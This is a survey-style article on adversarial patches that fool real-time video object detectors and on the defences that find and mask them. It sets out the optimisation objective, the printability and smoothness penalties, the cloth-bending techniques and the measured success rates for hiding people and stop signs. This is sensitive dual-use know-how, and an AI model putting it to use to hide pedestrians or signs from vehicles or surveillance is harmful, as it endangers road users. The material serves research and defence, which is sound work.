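# Adversarial patches against real-time video object detectors, and defences that find and remove them

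## How detectors read live video and what an adversarial patch is

An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars run detectors on the video from their cameras, and so do surveillance systems that look for people. An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually printed, that covers a small area of the scene and is optimised to make a neural network give a wrong output. For example, a detector can fail to draw a box around a person wearing the right pattern on a T-shirt, even when the person is in plain view of the camera. Researchers have studied these patches since 2017, together with defences that find the patch in the video and cover it up.

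### From one frame to a list of boxes

A frame reaches the detector as a grid of pixel values. Convolutional layers slide small filters across it, and each layer outputs a feature map, a grid whose values are high wherever a filter's pattern appears. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to things like cars and people. The later maps are coarser, so one cell may stand for a 16-by-16-pixel square. The maps preserve position, so a high value in the upper left of a map comes from something in the upper left of the image.

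Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, built the classic two-stage detector on such a map. For an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, the map has about 60 by 40 cells. At each cell the network considers nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, roughly 20,000 candidates in total, and estimates whether each one contains an object of any kind. The detector then removes near-duplicates, which leaves about 2,000 candidates, and passes the best 300 to a second stage that names the class and tightens the box. The whole process took 198 milliseconds per image, or five frames per second.

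Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) removed the separate proposal stage in *You Only Look Once*. Their network, YOLO, divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass at 45 frames per second. It also predicts a confidence for each box, which it is trained to match to the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by how well the box fits that object. Multiplying this confidence by the probability of each class gives the box's final score for that class. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who develop detectors of this single-stage family, say in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that these are now the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry.

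Two steps turn the candidates into the final list. The system first discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. It then removes duplicates, which most detectors do by non-maximum suppression: they keep the highest-scoring box, delete the others that overlap it too much, and repeat with the next highest. The default version of YOLO26, which outputs at most 300 boxes, skips the second step because it is trained to give one box per object. An optional version produces 8,400 candidates and still needs duplicates removed.

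A patch can hide an object by pushing the scores of its candidate boxes below the detector's threshold. In an invented example, three candidate boxes cover a pedestrian, with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, and the threshold is 0.5. All three pass, duplicate removal keeps the first, and the car's planning software receives one pedestrian. When the pedestrian wears a patch, the scores fall to 0.41, 0.33 and 0.18, and no box passes. The planner gets no warning, because the detector's output is the same as for an empty stretch of road. The attacker has to push down every candidate, since a single box at 0.52 would still be reported as a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would also restore this detection, but it would cause more false alarms elsewhere.

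### How researchers score a detector

Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000 pixels, so the IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or about 0.67.

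A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds a set value, typically 0.5, as Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, explain. The shifted box above passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.75. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step raises recall and usually costs precision, and the resulting pairs trace a curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) gives the usual formula:

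AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the detector's highest precision at any recall of r or more. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Often it is also a mean over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so boxes that fit objects more closely raise the score.

AP reflects both the objects a patch hides and the false ones it creates. If a patch completely hides nine of ten pedestrians, recall cannot exceed 0.1, so neither can AP, even if the remaining box is perfect. If a patch makes the detector report objects that aren't there, precision falls. But AP can understate the harm because it covers all confidence thresholds. A pedestrian whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 may still earn credit if few false alarms score higher, even though a car with its threshold fixed at 0.5 would miss that pedestrian. This is a good reason to also report the attack success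 rate, which is the share of attacked cases in which the detector gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures.

### Video and the frame budget

Live video limits how long a detector can spend on each frame. Redmon and colleagues counted a detector as real-time if it handled at least 30 frames per second, which allows about 33 milliseconds per frame. The detector and any defence must both run within this time, called the frame budget.

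On good hardware, the detector now uses only a small part of the time available for each frame. Jocher and colleagues measured 1.7 milliseconds per image for the smallest YOLO26 model and 11.8 for the largest on an Nvidia T4, a server graphics card. The models' mAP ranged from 40.9 to 57.5 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A defence that ran the largest model four times per frame would take about 47 milliseconds and miss the deadline. Roadside equipment has less computing power. *Analytical and Convolutional Neural Network-Based Motion-Vector Propagation for Efficient Video Object Detection* (2026) describes traffic-monitoring devices that must locate vehicles under strict limits on delay, energy and heat.

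The simplest way to process video is to run the full detector on every frame. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) call this the accuracy-oriented approach in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats a lot of work, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. The approach they call performance-oriented runs the full detector only on key frames, for instance one frame in ten, and estimates the results for the frames between.

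The estimate works by splitting the network in two. A heavy front part turns pixels into feature maps, and a light back part turns feature maps into boxes. On a key frame both parts run. On the frames that follow, a cheaper program computes the optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved, and shifts the key frame's feature map to match. Only the light back part then has to run. The shift, known as warping, follows the rule

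V(x+dx, y+dy, k+1) = V(x, y, k)

where V(x, y, k) is the value at position (x, y) in frame k, and (dx, dy) is the movement at that position. V can be a pixel value or a value in a feature map. If a car's headlight sits at (100, 50) and the flow there is (8, 0), the headlight's value moves to (108, 50) in the next frame. On a feature map with cells 16 pixels wide, the same movement is half a cell, so the system blends the values of neighbouring cells. Estimating the flow rests on the assumption that a point keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. Shadows and reflections break that assumption, and a child who steps out from behind a parked van has no earlier position to copy from.

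Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Flow for Video Recognition*, worked out how much time this saves. If an in-between frame costs a fraction r of a full one, and one frame in l is a key frame, the speed-up is

s = l / (1 + (l − 1) r)

The flow network needed about one thirteenth of the arithmetic of the feature network, so with one key frame in every ten frames, the formula predicts a speed-up of nearly 6. The measured speed-up was 5, from 4.05 to 20.25 frames per second, while mAP fell from 73.9 to 73.1. A smaller flow network reached 41 frames per second but lowered mAP to 69.5.

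Those speeds are for 2016 graphics cards. The idea is still used in small devices, but what the system carries forward has changed. The 2026 traffic-monitoring design moves the boxes from frame to frame, using motion vectors already computed during video compression. *Albireo* (2026) leaves the detector unchanged and controls when it runs. It notes in its related-work section that carrying features forward typically requires special modules or retraining for each detector.

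An attack on a key frame can also affect later frames, because the detector reuses the key frame's features. If a patch hides a pedestrian in a key frame, the warped features can keep the pedestrian hidden for the next nine frames, making a total of a third of a second at 30 frames per second. Removing the patch's effect from a key frame can likewise give later frames clean features.

### What a patch attacker can do

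Research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to fool a network, mostly began with an attacker who may change every pixel but only slightly, say by 8 brightness levels out of 255, so that people notice nothing. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their attacker touches only a small part of the image but may put anything there. With x for the original image, p for the patch, and m for a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, the attacked image is

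x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The patch p can contain any colours, but the mask m limits the area it covers. For example, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels replaces one per cent of the pixels in a frame of 640 by 640.

One pattern also has to work in many scenes. Brown and colleagues optimised theirs over many images, positions, sizes and angles at once, so whoever uses the sticker doesn't need to know the background, lighting or camera angle. They demonstrated it on an image classifier, a network that gives a whole picture a single label. The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the sticker on the table, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence.

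For object detectors, they expected a milder effect: the toaster patch would be detected as a toaster without affecting how the rest of the picture was read. That would be an appearing attack, which makes the detector report an object that is not there. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there. This is harder because the patch has to lower the scores of boxes filled mostly with an ordinary, fully visible person. Someone evading surveillance would want a hiding attack. On a road, either kind could cause harm, since a car might brake for an object that is not there or fail to brake for a pedestrian.

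Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker can see inside it and calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the scores. A black-box attacker works without that access. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), the attacker sees only the output scores and has to learn by trial. An earlier black-box attack in the paper's comparison used up to 110,000 queries to lower AP to 23.2%.

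Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, argue that white-box access is a reasonable assumption for driving, because an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a vehicle's model. Zheng and colleagues adopt it because it gives defenders the worst case to test against. For surveillance, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes that the wearer designs the patch with white-box access to one person detector and hopes that it also works on unknown detectors, whatever the camera's distance and angle.

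### Why attackers do not alter the whole frame

A faint change to every pixel would be harder for people to spot, but an attacker in the street has almost no way to apply one. Eykholt and colleagues describe the obstacles to attacking a road sign this way. The attacker can put stickers on the sign but cannot alter the background, which keeps changing as the car approaches. A camera may not register a change of a few brightness levels, and printers reproduce colours inaccurately. Han and colleagues add that these faint changes depend on the exact image, so the attacker would have to know each frame in advance or compute new changes for every frame as it arrives. An intruder with control of the camera's data link could do that, but could just as well replace the live video with old footage.

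Early experiments fit this account. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) tested Faster R-CNN on stop signs printed with three perturbation patterns. The detector still detected the signs with the two milder patterns and had trouble only with the heavily altered one.

Imperceptible changes to an image can survive printing and photographing, though. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed six photographs, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the results to a classifier. An ordinary digital attack with a limit of 8 levels out of 255 fooled the classifier on all six digital files, but on only three of the photographed printouts. When the researchers used photographs of real printouts to guide the optimisation, the classifier got none right, even with a limit of 4 levels. Each attacked picture was a flat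 print whose every pixel the attacker had chosen, so the attack did not have to deal with a changing background, and the case against whole-frame attacks on live video mostly still holds.

In their other experiment, run in a driving simulator, a patch with no limit on its colours cut a detector's AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 43.29% to zero. A patch that changed the colours of the surface beneath it by no more than 8 levels cut AP to 4.22%. Many defences search for garish, unnatural texture, and a patch that faint would have little of it.

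## 2017–2020: Printed patches that hide signs and people

Two 2017 papers gave good evidence that printed attacks did not work on object detectors. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* reported that printouts of pictures altered to fool YOLO were ineffective, probably because the camera's distance kept changing. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier. The classifier had received a picture cropped to the sign and resized, but a detector receives the whole scene, so the sign's size and position vary, as does the fit of the box around it.

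The toaster sticker also failed when Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted it into a photograph in *DPatch*. Faster R-CNN still detected the objects around it, as Brown and colleagues had expected. The sticker's designers had not optimised it against any of the detector's candidate boxes. By 2020, however, researchers had filmed stop signs, people and a parked car that detectors missed in most frames.

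### The objective behind the patches

To make a hiding patch, the attacker starts with random colours, pastes the pattern into a batch of training pictures and runs the detector. With white-box access, a program can then change the pattern slightly to lower the scores and repeat this many times, while the detector itself stays fixed. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used an objective that is typical of this period. With the averaging written out, the quantity to minimise is

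L(p) = E[S(A(p, x, t))] + α · NPS(p) + β · TV(p)

Here A(p, x, t) is the training picture x with the patch p pasted in after a random change t, such as a small rotation. S is the detector's highest score for an object in that picture, and E is the average over pictures and random changes. NPS is a penalty for colours that do not print well, TV is a penalty for rough texture, and α and β are their weights.

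S is the highest score of any candidate box, because a single surviving box is enough for a detection. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) instead add up the scores of all the candidates except those already far below the detection threshold, so that the optimisation only suppresses boxes that could still reveal the person.

The attacker also has to choose whether to lower a box's object confidence, its class probability, or the product of the two. Thys and colleagues tried all three on YOLOv2, a 2016 version of YOLO, using photographs of pedestrians. Recall fell from 100% to 26% with a patch made to lower object confidence, to 39% with one made to lower the product, and to 78% with one made to lower only the probability of "person". A patch of random noise left recall at 87%. The starting figure is 100% because the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers.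 One of the patches made to lower the product looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one.

The average, E, makes the patch work from more than one viewpoint. This technique is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye and colleagues had introduced it for classifiers. A pattern optimised for a single view can depend on exact pixel values that change as soon as the camera moves. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) found that their first stop signs failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation. Many attackers also vary the size, brightness and contrast of the pattern and add noise. Brown and colleagues found that their universal patch, which had to work everywhere, needed to be much larger than one made for a single picture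 and position.

TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

Keeping the total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels low gives a patch broad areas of colour instead of speckle. A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 adds 0.6 to this total if the pixel below it also has 0.2 and the one to its right has 0.8. A distant camera blends neighbouring pixels, so speckle averages out and loses its effect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019). Their roughest pattern hid the wearer in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of filmed ones. A smoother pattern did so in 74% of digital frames and 57% of filmed ones.

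NPS is the non-printability score. For every pixel it takes the distance to the nearest colour in a set C of colours that a printer can produce:

NPS(p) = Σ min |p(i,j) − c|, with the minimum over all c in C

A pixel whose nearest printable colour is 0.3 away adds 0.3 to the penalty. Without this term, the pattern might depend on a bright green that prints as olive. Xu and colleagues replaced the term with a function that predicts how each colour will look on cloth, and applied it to the pattern during the optimisation. Both penalties also affect defenders, because they remove some of the speckle and extreme colour that a filter might look for.

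### Patches that do not touch the object

Liu and colleagues trained their patch, DPatch, to disrupt the detector's boxes and class labels together. A 40-by-40-pixel patch in the corner of the picture cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1 to 2.9 on a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. They report that YOLO's mAP fell from 65.7 to zero, but the scores they list for the 20 classes average 3.4. They also mapped the regions that the detectors picked out as likely objects, and most were in the corner with the patch.

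Liu and colleagues did not print their patch, and it could not have been printed, because the optimisation did not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the range that printers and screens can show. Lee and Kolter noticed this in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) and repeated the attack on YOLOv3, the 2018 version, with valid colours and random positions. The detector's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell only from 55.4 to 39.6.

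Their own patch lowered mAP to 13.8. They designed it to increase the detector's error on the real objects, dropping DPatch's aim of making the detector report one object at the patch. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, which is usual for live detection, mAP fell from 40.9 to 7.2. They also printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam running YOLOv3 live. Objects that the patch did not touch vanished from the output, including moving ones, although the patch was weaker on distant objects and failed on some that were detected with very high confidence. The demonstration included no count of frames, but it shows that a defence cannot assume that the patch lies on the object it hides.

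### Stop signs on video

Eykholt and colleagues, whose stop signs had failed in 2017, succeeded a year later. They put either a full-size poster or two rectangular stickers on a stop sign and filmed it, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until it left the picture. They had optimised both patterns on YOLOv2, and they ran both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN on the videos. The table gives the frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

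| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 202 of 236 (86%) | 156 of 215 (73%) | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 189 of 220 (86%) | 84 of 209 (40%) | 146 of 248 (59%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

The figures for Faster R-CNN probably overstate the attack's success. That detector discarded every box with a score below 80%, whereas the threshold for YOLOv2 was 10%. A stop sign that Faster R-CNN recognised with 75% confidence therefore counted as hidden.

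Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, with stickers on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLOv2 detected stop signs that were not there in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They spent less time on this attack and called the results preliminary.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly, with a threshold of only 30%. They changed the red part of a printed stop sign so that every candidate region on it would get the wrong class. Then they drove towards it across a car park at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet (60 metres) away, with a phone filming through the windscreen. A real stop sign stood beside the altered one, and the detector found the real one in every frame, so distance and poor light don't explain the results for the altered sign.

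They tested three altered signs. The first, meant to look like a person to the detector, appeared in 405 frames. The detector recognised it as a stop sign in one frame, reported a person in 190 and reported nothing in the other 214. The second sign was meant to look like a sports ball, and the third was not meant to look like any particular object. The detector never recognised either as a stop sign, in 445 frames of the second and 367 of the third.

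Chen and colleagues photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The person sign worked in 14 of the 15 photographs, but a less conspicuous version of it worked in only two. Averaging over transformations protects a pattern only against the changes the attacker included. All three of the stronger signs failed at 60 degrees, the sharpest angle, and the team says it had not simulated that kind of distortion.

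They also ran seven other detectors on these photographs. Six of them recognised the sign without a target in all 15. The person sign was more effective, and three detectors recognised it in four photographs or fewer.

### From cardboard to clothing

People are harder to hide than stop signs. A stop sign is flat and always looks much the same, and a printed pattern can cover nearly all of it. People differ in size, clothes and pose, and a patch on the chest leaves the face, hands and legs in view.

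Thys and colleagues dealt with this variety by optimising their patch on photographs of many real people. They printed it about 40 centimetres square, held it in front of the body and filmed the result with YOLOv2 running. They judged that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right position, but they did not count people, frames or successes in the filmed test. Their recall figure of 26% comes only from patches pasted into photographs.

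Xu and colleagues re-optimised the patch of Thys and colleagues on their own training videos and printed it on a T-shirt, but YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of filmed frames. Unlike cardboard, a shirt creases differently with every step, which shifts parts of the pattern relative to each other. The random changes usually applied when optimising a patch, such as rotation and resizing, do not reproduce this because they move the whole pattern together.

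To imitate creases, Xu and colleagues used a thin plate spline, a formula for smoothly bending a flat sheet. For a point q = (x, y) on the shirt, the sideways movement is

Δ(q) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(‖qᵢ − q‖), where U(r) = r² log r

and a second formula of the same form gives the vertical movement. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole sheet. The sum adds local bending around a set of control points qᵢ. To get realistic values, they filmed people moving in a T-shirt with a printed checkerboard and tracked the corners of its squares from frame to frame. They then bent the pattern in these measured ways during the optimisation.

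The test used 24 videos totalling 928 frames. Two or three people walked through each scene, one of them wearing the patterned shirt. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | Digital | Filmed indoors | Filmed outdoors | New places and people | All filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
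| New pattern without cloth bending | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| New pattern with cloth bending | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |

Modelling the cloth raised the success rate in filmed tests by 20 percentage points. The gain was similar for a shirt made against Faster R-CNN, whose success rate rose from 26% to 47%. The detectors used a high confidence threshold of 0.7, at which they still found over 97% of people in ordinary clothes. They would have detected the wearer more often at a lower threshold.

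Wu and colleagues found no benefit from modelling cloth. They took 360 photographs of one person in several patterned sweatshirts at ten places. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, but bending the pattern during optimisation made it weaker. They think the extra distortion made a good pattern harder to find. Their result may also differ from that of Xu and colleagues because they simulated random crumpling and tested on still photographs, while Xu and colleagues copied the creases of a real shirt and tested on people walking.

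*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports the highest success rates for clothing. It models wrinkles, the curve of the body, viewing angle and partial covering, and gives a digital success rate of 87% against YOLOv2. On film, the rate was up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving. "Up to" suggests that the 100% is a best case, so it is not comparable with the T-shirt's average of 57%.

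### Screens on a car

A single printed pattern has to work from every viewing angle. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) instead describes screens on a car that change the pattern as the viewing angle changes. The researchers fixed one screen to the back and one to the left side of a car parked in an underground car park. They moved a phone camera around the car at a distance of four metres and switched the patterns by hand. YOLOv2, with a threshold of 0.5, failed to report a car in 80% of frames over a quarter circle. When the camera filmed only the left side, a single unchanging pattern hid the car in 90% of frames.

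The 80% includes frames in which the detector called the car a bus or a truck, and a driving system would still brake for those. The researchers made a second set of patterns to rule this out, and with these the detector reported no vehicle of any of the three kinds in 72% of frames. Patterns made for one car also worked on two other models, in 71% and 51% of frames. Sunlight was a bigger problem. Outdoors at noon the rate fell to 23%, because reflections washed out the screens. (Attacks on a whole vehicle's control system are a separate question, since such a system does more than detect objects.)

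### Why printed patches lose strength, and why frames differ

Patches nearly always succeed more often in digital tests than in filmed ones. To find out why, Wu and colleagues printed 20 photographs, laid printed patches on the people in them and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" kept each patch flat and in the right place. The patches still worked only slightly better than large posters held by real people, and much worse than in the digital tests. They conclude that the camera causes most of the loss, through limited resolution, image processing and compression.

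Part of the digital effect comes from covering the body. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests, YOLOv2's AP for people was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with a plain grey rectangle and 10.7 with the optimised patch. The rest depends on the exact pattern. The YOLOv2 patch performed poorly when they held it upside down in front of the camera.

The camera's view of a pattern changes during a video, which can weaken the attack. The T-shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees from straight ahead. At 30 degrees the body hid part of the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve it. The result also depended on the wearer's pose. YOLOv2 missed a person running on the spot in 63% of frames, a crouching person in 53% and a sitting person in 32%. A hand in front of the shirt could also stop it from working. When the camera came close to Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign,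 the stickers began to slide out of the picture and the detector recognised the sign in many frames. The poster avoided this because some of its pattern stayed in view as long as the sign did.

The objective adds to this instability. Xu and colleagues stop counting a box once its score falls below a chosen threshold, so lowering the score further does not improve the objective. A wearer's highest-scoring box may therefore score 0.65 in one frame, just under the threshold of 0.7, and 0.75 in the next, after the wearer moves half a step to the side.

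The effect on a working system depends on how it combines frames. A success rate of 57% means that the detector still finds the wearer in 43% of frames, or about 13 times a second at 30 frames per second. If frames were independent, the wearer would escape detection in ten consecutive frames only 0.4% of the time. In practice neighbouring frames are similar, so long gaps are more likely than that. A surveillance system that raises an alarm after one detection would probably catch the wearer quickly. But Eykholt and colleagues expect a car to rely on the majority of its recent frames, and the detector missed their stop signs in most frames.

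### What researchers believed by 2020

By 2020, experiments had shown that a printed pattern could make a detector miss a sign or a person in most frames of a video, at least at short range and with white-box access to the model. The evidence that a pattern would also work on models it was not made for was much weaker. A T-shirt pattern made for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN worked on the other in at most 13% of digital frames. A single pattern optimised against both reached 53% and 47%, but this requires access to both models. The screens on the car hid it from YOLOv3 in at most 14% of frames and did not work on two detectors of the R-CNN family. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) says that patterns transfer poorly from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3 because YOLOv3 detects small objects better and can give one box several labels.

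Wu and colleagues reported a partial exception. In digital tests, their YOLOv2 patch cut the AP of YOLOv3 from 81.6 to 18.1, almost as low as a patch made for YOLOv3 did. But the YOLOv2 patterns did not transfer well when printed on sweatshirts. Later researchers worked on this poor transfer and on the patches' garish look.

The detectors in these experiments date from 2015 to 2019, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Later detectors share the basic weakness, though. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports black-box digital attacks that used a new patch for each picture. The attacks suppressed the most confidently detected class in 78% of pictures for YOLOv5 and in 59% for YOLOS, which uses the newer transformer design.

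## 2018–2022: The first patch filters and defences with proofs

The early patches had two properties that a filter could look for. A small group of pixels had an unusually strong influence on the network's output, and the pattern was full of sharp changes in brightness. The first filters used these properties to clean pictures before they reached an image classifier, and defences for detectors came later.

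### Two filters and the attacks that beat them

Hayes's digital watermarking defence (2018) calculates how much a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The results form a saliency map, in which a patch tends to appear as a dense cluster of high values, and the filter masks such clusters. Hayes reported that a classifier with this filter correctly classified 63% of 400 photographs that each contained a patch of 42 by 42 pixels. According to *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), the filter also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 12%. *Jujutsu* (2021) attributes such losses to the filter's thresholds, which are fixed in advance and can also be exceeded by features of ordinary pictures.

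Local gradients smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues published in 2019, looks for sharp texture. It measures how abruptly brightness changes around each pixel, scales the result, ignores low values, and then darkens the pixel accordingly:

x̂ = x · (1 − λ g(x))

Here x is the pixel's brightness, g(x) is the scaled measure of change, and λ sets the filter's strength. In an invented example with λ = 2, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and g(x) = 0.4 drops to 0.8 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.16. A pixel of the same brightness on a smooth wall, where g(x) is 0, stays at 0.8. The filter needs no information from the classifier, so it takes little computation, but it can also darken lettering and other fine detail.

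Chiang and colleagues first attacked both filters with patches designed without knowledge of them, and mostly reproduced the published results. They then ran an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. They included each filter in the optimisation, so that the patch had to work after filtering. The table gives the classifier's remaining accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

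| Filter | Attacker knew about the filter | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

These attackers could place the patch only in a corner of the picture, so they were weaker than a real attacker might be.

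Gradient smoothing was easy to include in the attack because it mostly multiplies pixel values, and a program can calculate how changing the patch affects the result. Digital watermarking cuts out whole regions, so the same calculation doesn't show the attacker how to improve the patch. Chiang and colleagues got around this by ignoring the cut in that calculation. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this technique in 2018, when they broke defences against faint changes to the whole image.

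A test of this kind gives only an upper limit on a defence's accuracy under attack, since a better attack might lower it. Gradient smoothing was still vulnerable in 2025, when Zheng and colleagues found that attackers could bypass it fairly easily by optimising the patch to be smooth.

### From tests to proofs

Chiang and colleagues responded with the first certified defence against patches, one with a proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed on a given picture. It calculates the range that each value in the network could take. Suppose a value in the first layer is 2a − b, where pixel a lies inside the patch and pixel b lies outside it and equals 0.3. The attacker can set a to anything from 0 to 1, so the value must lie between −0.3 and 1.7. The defence uses these ranges to calculate those of the next layer, and so on to the output. If the correct class's lowest possible score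 is above the highest possible score of every other class, no pattern in that position can change the label.

The program then has to repeat this for every patch position. A square patch n pixels wide has (m − n + 1)² positions in a square picture m pixels wide, which comes to 784 for a 5-pixel patch in a 32-pixel picture and 37,249 for a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture. The ranges also tend to be much wider than necessary, so the network needs special training to make them useful. *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes that this training takes a lot of computation and does not scale to large networks or high-resolution pictures. Even so, Chiang and colleagues could prove a higher accuracy than the two filters kept under attack, according to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022).

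### Why one mask must cover the patch

The minority reports defence, which McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020, slides a mask across the picture and runs an ordinary classifier on each masked version, without calculating ranges. If the picture contains a patch, most versions still show at least part of it and may get the wrong label. A few neighbouring mask positions cover the patch completely, and their labels form a consistent minority that disagrees with the rest. The system treats such a minority as a sign of an attack.

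The proof depends on a mask that is large enough, and moves in small enough steps, to cover the patch wherever it is. Suppose a picture is 12 by 12 pixels and the patch is at most 3 by 3. Let the masks be 5 columns wide and start at columns 1, 4, 7 and 10, with the last one cut off at the picture's edge. The mask over columns 1 to 5 covers any patch that starts in column 1, 2 or 3, and the mask over columns 4 to 8 covers any patch that starts in column 4, 5 or 6. The same holds up to column 10, the last column where a 3-pixel-wide patch can start. The same starting points work for the rows, so 4 × 4 = 16 square masks cover every position. In general, a mask that moves s pixels at a time must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch of width p.

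Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture "stop sign" under all 16 masks, and an attacker adds a patch. One of the masks hides every pixel the attacker changed. Under that mask the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so the classifier still labels it "stop sign", whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows. If the patch changes the label of the unmasked picture to "speed limit", the two labels differ and the system can raise an alarm. The attacker therefore cannot get a wrong label accepted without an alarm.

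The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. In the example, no mask would fully cover a patch 4 pixels wide in columns 3 to 6. The guarantee also fails for any picture in which one of the masks hides so much of the sign that the classifier gets it wrong even without a patch. The defence needs one run of the classifier, or network pass, for each mask and one for the unmasked picture, which makes 17 passes here.

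In *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) distinguish this kind of certificate, which guarantees an alarm, from a recovery certificate, which guarantees the correct label. Recovery is harder because the system must determine which of the conflicting labels is correct. *PatchCleanser* does this by adding a second mask to each masked picture whose label differs from the majority. If the first mask covers the patch, a second mask should not change the label. The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks.

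### PatchGuard masks features instead of pixels

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, also aimed to recover the correct label, but without running the network once for every mask. Their defence uses a network in which each feature has a small receptive field, the area of the picture that can influence it. In ordinary networks this area can be larger than the whole picture, so a small patch can reach most of the features. If the receptive field is r pixels wide, neighbouring fields are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, the patch can reach at most

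⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a patch of 32 pixels, a receptive field of 17 and a spacing of 8, that is 48 / 8 = 6, or at most 36 features in total.

Each feature contributes evidence for each class, and a standard classifier adds or averages this evidence, so a few extreme values can decide the result. Suppose 20 features each give one point to "stop sign", and a patch takes control of two of them. The other 18 still give "stop sign" 18 points, so the two corrupted features need more than 9 points each to make another class win. PatchGuard searches for a region with suspiciously strong evidence and masks it, which removes those points. If the attacker keeps the two values low enough to avoid the mask, they cannot outweigh the other 18. The proof is based on the attack failing in both cases.

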